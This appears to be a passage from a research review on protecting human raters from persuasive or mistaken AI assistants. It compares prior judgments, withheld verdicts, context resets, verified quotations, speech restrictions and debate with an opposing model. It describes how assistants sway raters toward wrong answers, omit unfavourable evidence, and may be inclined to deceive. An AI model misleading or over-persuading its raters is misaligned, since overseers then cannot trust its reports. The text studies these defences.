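**Judging before seeing the assistant's view** takes little effort and gives the developer a record of who changed their mind, but it doesn't seem to protect people much. In the loan experiment, people decided alone first, yet those with the GPT-4 chatbot usually gave up their right answers when the model was wrong. Recchia's participants gave probabilities first and also moved towards wrong answers. None of these experiments included a group that skipped the first judgment, so it may still have a small benefit.

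Withholding the assistant's verdict altogether has better support. Google DeepMind's raters accepted more of the model's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, but not when they saw only search results and quotations. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that in peer review, whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a score. Their own ratings suggest this has a limit, because a critique can imply a score without stating one.

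**Resets** remove the rater's earlier doubts and mistakes from the model's context, so it can't adapt to them or agree with them unless the rater repeats them in the new question. Resets don't correct an error the model makes every time, as in the question about leadership styles. No experiment described here randomly assigned raters to use resets, so it isn't clear how much they help.

Results on personalisation suggest that an assistant may be almost as persuasive when it doesn't remember the rater. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and politics. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. All the models could still adapt during the conversation, so these figures measure only the benefit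 of knowing about the person beforehand.

**Checkable quotations** guard against invented evidence. Khan and colleagues tested them in both debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when advisers could only make arguments, more accurate when they could combine arguments with verified quotations, and most accurate when they could only quote. Any free text gave an adviser arguing for the wrong answer room to explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find quotations alone hard to follow.

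Verified quotations do little to protect a rater from omissions. Every human judge in that experiment had them, and the most common cause of error in consultancy was still a passage that the consultant never quoted. Quotations protect a rater much better if the rater can search the source, as Bowman's participants could with the stories. For the ibuprofen answer, the rater would open the leaflet and read the line after the one the assistant quoted.

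**Restricting what the assistant may say** has shown promise in settings other than rating. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that a later correction reversed the change in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. An accuracy rule helps less when the assistant is sincerely mistaken or chooses which true statements to present. Limiting length might also help, since the models became much less persuasive at 55 words per message, but it would also cut useful information, and nobody has tested it on raters.

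**A second model that argues back** has the strongest evidence of these safeguards, because only it supplies the missing passage. Judges were about ten points more accurate with an opponent present, both in Khan's experiment and in the one with human experts. Selection for persuasiveness also had the opposite effect in debate. As debaters got better at persuading GPT-4-Turbo, its verdicts became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. An argument that misleads a judge who hears one side may fail once an opponent can quote against it. Consistent with this, human judges did worse with the weaker debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5.

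The protection depends on the opponent having more knowledge than the judge. It disappeared in the two pairings of recent models where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. A copy of the assistant may also make the same mistake about ibuprofen and so raise no objection. Khan and colleagues add that their debaters were trained with RLHF and tended to be honest, so it is unclear whether debate would work as well with models inclined to deceive.
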